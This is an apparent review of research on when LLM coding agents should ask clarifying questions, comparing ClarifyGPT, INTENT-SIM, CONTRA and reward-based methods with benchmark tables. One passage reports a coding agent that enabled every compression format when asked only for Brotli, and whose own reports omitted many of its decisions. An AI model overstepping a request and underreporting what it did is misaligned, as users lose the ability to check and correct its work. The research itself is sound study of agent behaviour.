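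The definition of answerability is also too narrow for requirements work because it treats everything outside the complete report as unknown to the user, which rules out tacit knowledge. One report described unwanted spaces in a PDF file, and the researchers' judge marked a question that included "Spaces in HTML output?" as unanswerable, although the user could probably have checked the HTML version. A model that learns from this definition will tend to avoid questions that might reveal something nobody had written down.

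### Adding a decision step

Developers can also leave the agent's model unchanged and add a separate step that decides whether to ask. *ClarifyGPT*, an early example from 2023, has a model write several programs for the same requirement and runs them on the same inputs. If their outputs differ, the model asks a question. This resembles comparing several readers, as Kamsties and colleagues recommend, but programs can also differ because one has a bug. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested *ClarifyGPT* with four recent models and found that only 17 percent of its questions were necessary.

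Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, compare possible replies from the user instead of possible results. In their method, INTENT-SIM, the model generates a clarifying question and ten possible replies. The method groups replies that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy, which is higher when the replies are spread more evenly across groups. If someone asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, the clarifying question might be whether they mean awards won or nominations. If eight replies mean "won" and two mean "nominations", the entropy is 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. If all the replies agree, a clarifying question probably isn't worth asking, even though the wording may be ambiguous in theory.

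The method separates uncertainty about what the user means from gaps in the model's knowledge. Asking the user doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, such as how many awards Houston won. The method also produces a score instead of a decision, so a developer can have the agent ask more often when mistakes are serious and less often when the user is in a hurry.

However, the score was only slightly informative with the older models that Zhang and Choi tested. Its performance at identifying requests that would benefit from clarification ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It beat the alternatives in four of six comparisons.

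Edwards and Schuster use one agent to write the code and a second to look for missing information and ask for clarification when needed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4 percent of a set of underspecified software problems, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent, and asked fewer questions about simple problems. *Curiosity by Design* had earlier used one model to recognize unclear requests and another to write the questions.

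The advantage was much smaller when Fang and colleagues tested agents on programming puzzles with only one to three details missing. Splitting the work among separate agents raised the average score for asking the right questions from 25 to 27 out of 100. Separate agents may help more when a request has obvious gaps than when it looks complete.

A developer can make a similar division within a single prompt. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent rate how much the request leaves open, separately from its confidence in its next action, and ask if the rating reaches a set limit. The prompt has the agent consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or probably had a specific one in mind. This is close to the distinction between a detail the customer deliberately left open and one the customer forgot to mention. But the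 limit is fixed, so it is the same for archiving as for deleting, which is harder to undo.

### Rewarding information

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* also leaves the agent unchanged, but trains a small second model to ask the questions. During training, the researchers know the user's true goal, *G*. They reward a question *Q* and its answer *A* according to how much more likely they make that goal in the model's estimate:

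reward = (1/L) [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

Here *x* is the conversation so far and *L* is the length of the written goal. Staying silent receives zero reward and a distracting question can receive a negative one, which discourages the model from asking when it already has enough information. The simulated user reveals details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise "Can you tell me more?" would receive a high reward.

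The researchers tested it in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Training cut the average from 4.2 questions per task to 1.3. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6 percent without questions to about 27 percent. Some of these gains amount to very few tasks, since the airline test has only 50. When the researchers varied the maximum number of questions, success peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell, probably because the extra conversation distracted the agent.

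In the second model, the agent decides whether to ask a question only after it has used a tool and seen the result. That is reasonable after a failed search, but if the first tool call deletes customer accounts, the question comes too late. The reward also measures how much an answer reveals about the goal, not how much damage it prevents.

### How CONTRA chooses its questions

CONTRA keeps a question only if different answers would make the program behave differently. The requirement for the water-tank pumps shows how this would work.

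1. The model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers. In every round, it searches once with its earlier questions in view and once without them, then merges duplicates. It stops when two rounds in a row produce nothing new or it reaches a limit. One question might be whether to test the average water level or the minimum.
2. It drops questions that don't concern how the program should behave. It also drops those that the requirement already answers, but only if it can quote the words that settle the matter.
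3. It writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. If at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on an output, it counts that output as stable, which reduces the effect of bugs. With readings from a tank with waves, programs that test the average and programs that test the minimum disagree about the pumps, so the question passes.
4. It asks the most useful remaining question, reads the reply and decides which of the others it still needs. It can stop at any point and may ask at most five questions.

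The third step depends on the test inputs. If all seven inputs described a tank with a steady water level, the programs would agree and CONTRA would drop the question that mattered most.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on ClarifyCodeBench, their collection of programming puzzles with missing details. The table gives averages for four models.

| Method | Questions that were necessary | Necessary questions asked | Combined score (F1) |
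|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides | 42% | 19% | 25 |
| Second agent, as in *Ask or Assume?* | 33% | 24% | 27 |
| *ClarifyGPT* | 17% | 28% | 20 |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% | 41 |

They also compared it with Claude Code and OpenHands, two widely used coding agents. All three ran on the same open model, Qwen3.8-27B, so the results don't show how well Claude Code asks questions when it runs on Anthropic's models.

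| | Claude Code | OpenHands | CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that were necessary | 21% | 14% | 19% |
| Necessary questions asked | 6% | 8% | 21% |
| Complete puzzles with a needless question | 5% | 32.5% | 5% |

CONTRA asked more than three times as many of the necessary questions as Claude Code but still missed four out of five. When the puzzle was complete, it interrupted the user no more often than Claude Code did.

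CONTRA raised the share of necessary questions that GPT-5.5 asked from 15 to 37 percent, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5 to 64.6 percent. The model may have guessed many of the missing details correctly, or written faulty programs even after it learned them. Either way, counting missed questions exaggerates the harm from not asking, much as counting ambiguous sentences did in the studies of software projects.

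The method also takes a lot of computation, because every question that reaches the third step requires six programs. A version that needs less computation chooses a question to ask before checking it. This avoided 66 to 96 percent of the checks and worked about as well for three of the four models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's combined score fell from 50 to 36.

Fang and colleagues also made a plugin for Claude Code that looks for such choices after the agent has finished. In one demonstration, a user asked for support for Brotli, a way of compressing web pages. After the agent reported success, the plugin listed five decisions the user might want to check. One was the agent's decision to announce support for every available compression format instead of adding only Brotli.

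In 40 trials, the plugin found 262 decisions, 116 of which appeared only in its independent review and not in the agent's own report. It also raised, from 3 to 46 percent, the share of reported decisions for which the agent explained what was unclear, what it had done and what else the user might have meant. Assumptions stated this way are useful because they name the alternative. The researchers didn't measure whether developers read them or corrected more mistakes.

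### How the methods compare with good requirements work

The table compares the methods on four things that a good analyst would be expected to do.

| Method | Catch an unnoticed misreading | Weigh the stakes | Ask what the person can answer | Know when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Only if training covered similar cases | No | Partly, through simulated replies | Asks at most once |
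| Wu and colleagues | Not tested | No | Partly, through simulated replies | Penalty for long conversations |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Perhaps, by asking about important kinds of information | Only the effect on success | Yes, for a typical user | Asks everything at once |
| Zhang and Choi | If the model's own question raises the other meaning | A developer can adjust how often to ask | No | Asks at most once |
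| Edwards and Schuster | If the second agent sees it | No | Not tested | Asks less about simple problems |
| Information gain | If a tool's result reveals it | No | Partly, through simulated replies | Silence beats a useless question |
| CONTRA | If its search suggests the question | No | No | Reconsiders after every reply |

CONTRA has the best chance of catching an unnoticed misreading because it looks for questions whether or not the agent is uncertain. Its search found most of the necessary questions within about four rounds, including many that the same models didn't ask without it. So a model can often generate the right question but doesn't while working on the task. The questions were about details that researchers had deliberately removed, though, and a real misreading may be harder to find. If no round of the search suggested testing the average water level, CONTRA would never write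 the programs that reveal the danger.

The methods are weakest at judging the stakes, meaning how much a wrong choice would matter. CONTRA's test checks whether an answer would change what the program does. If it wouldn't, the question has no value under the value-of-information formula. But a misplaced comma in a report and the deletion of a customer's records would both pass the test. An agent that works on a live database also can't safely try out both answers unless it has a copy. Dong and colleagues' agent does weigh the stakes, but only because the researchers tell it what they are.

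CONTRA also doesn't check whether the person can answer. The manager of the customer accounts may know which customers matter but not which date field the database uses for the last login. CONTRA could let through a question to the manager about that field because the choice changes the results, but the agent should look up the answer or ask whoever runs the database.

CONTRA stops in a similar way to an analyst who uses two of the rules Pitts and Browne describe. It stops searching when new rounds add nothing, then works through its list of questions until it judges that it needs no more answers. The questions that passed its checks included 50 percent of the necessary ones on average, but it asked only 38 percent of those necessary overall before it stopped or reached its limit of five. However, the share of its questions that were necessary rose from 22 to 45 percent. That tradeoff may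 be good when a wrong guess takes a few minutes to fix, but not when the agent is about to delete something.
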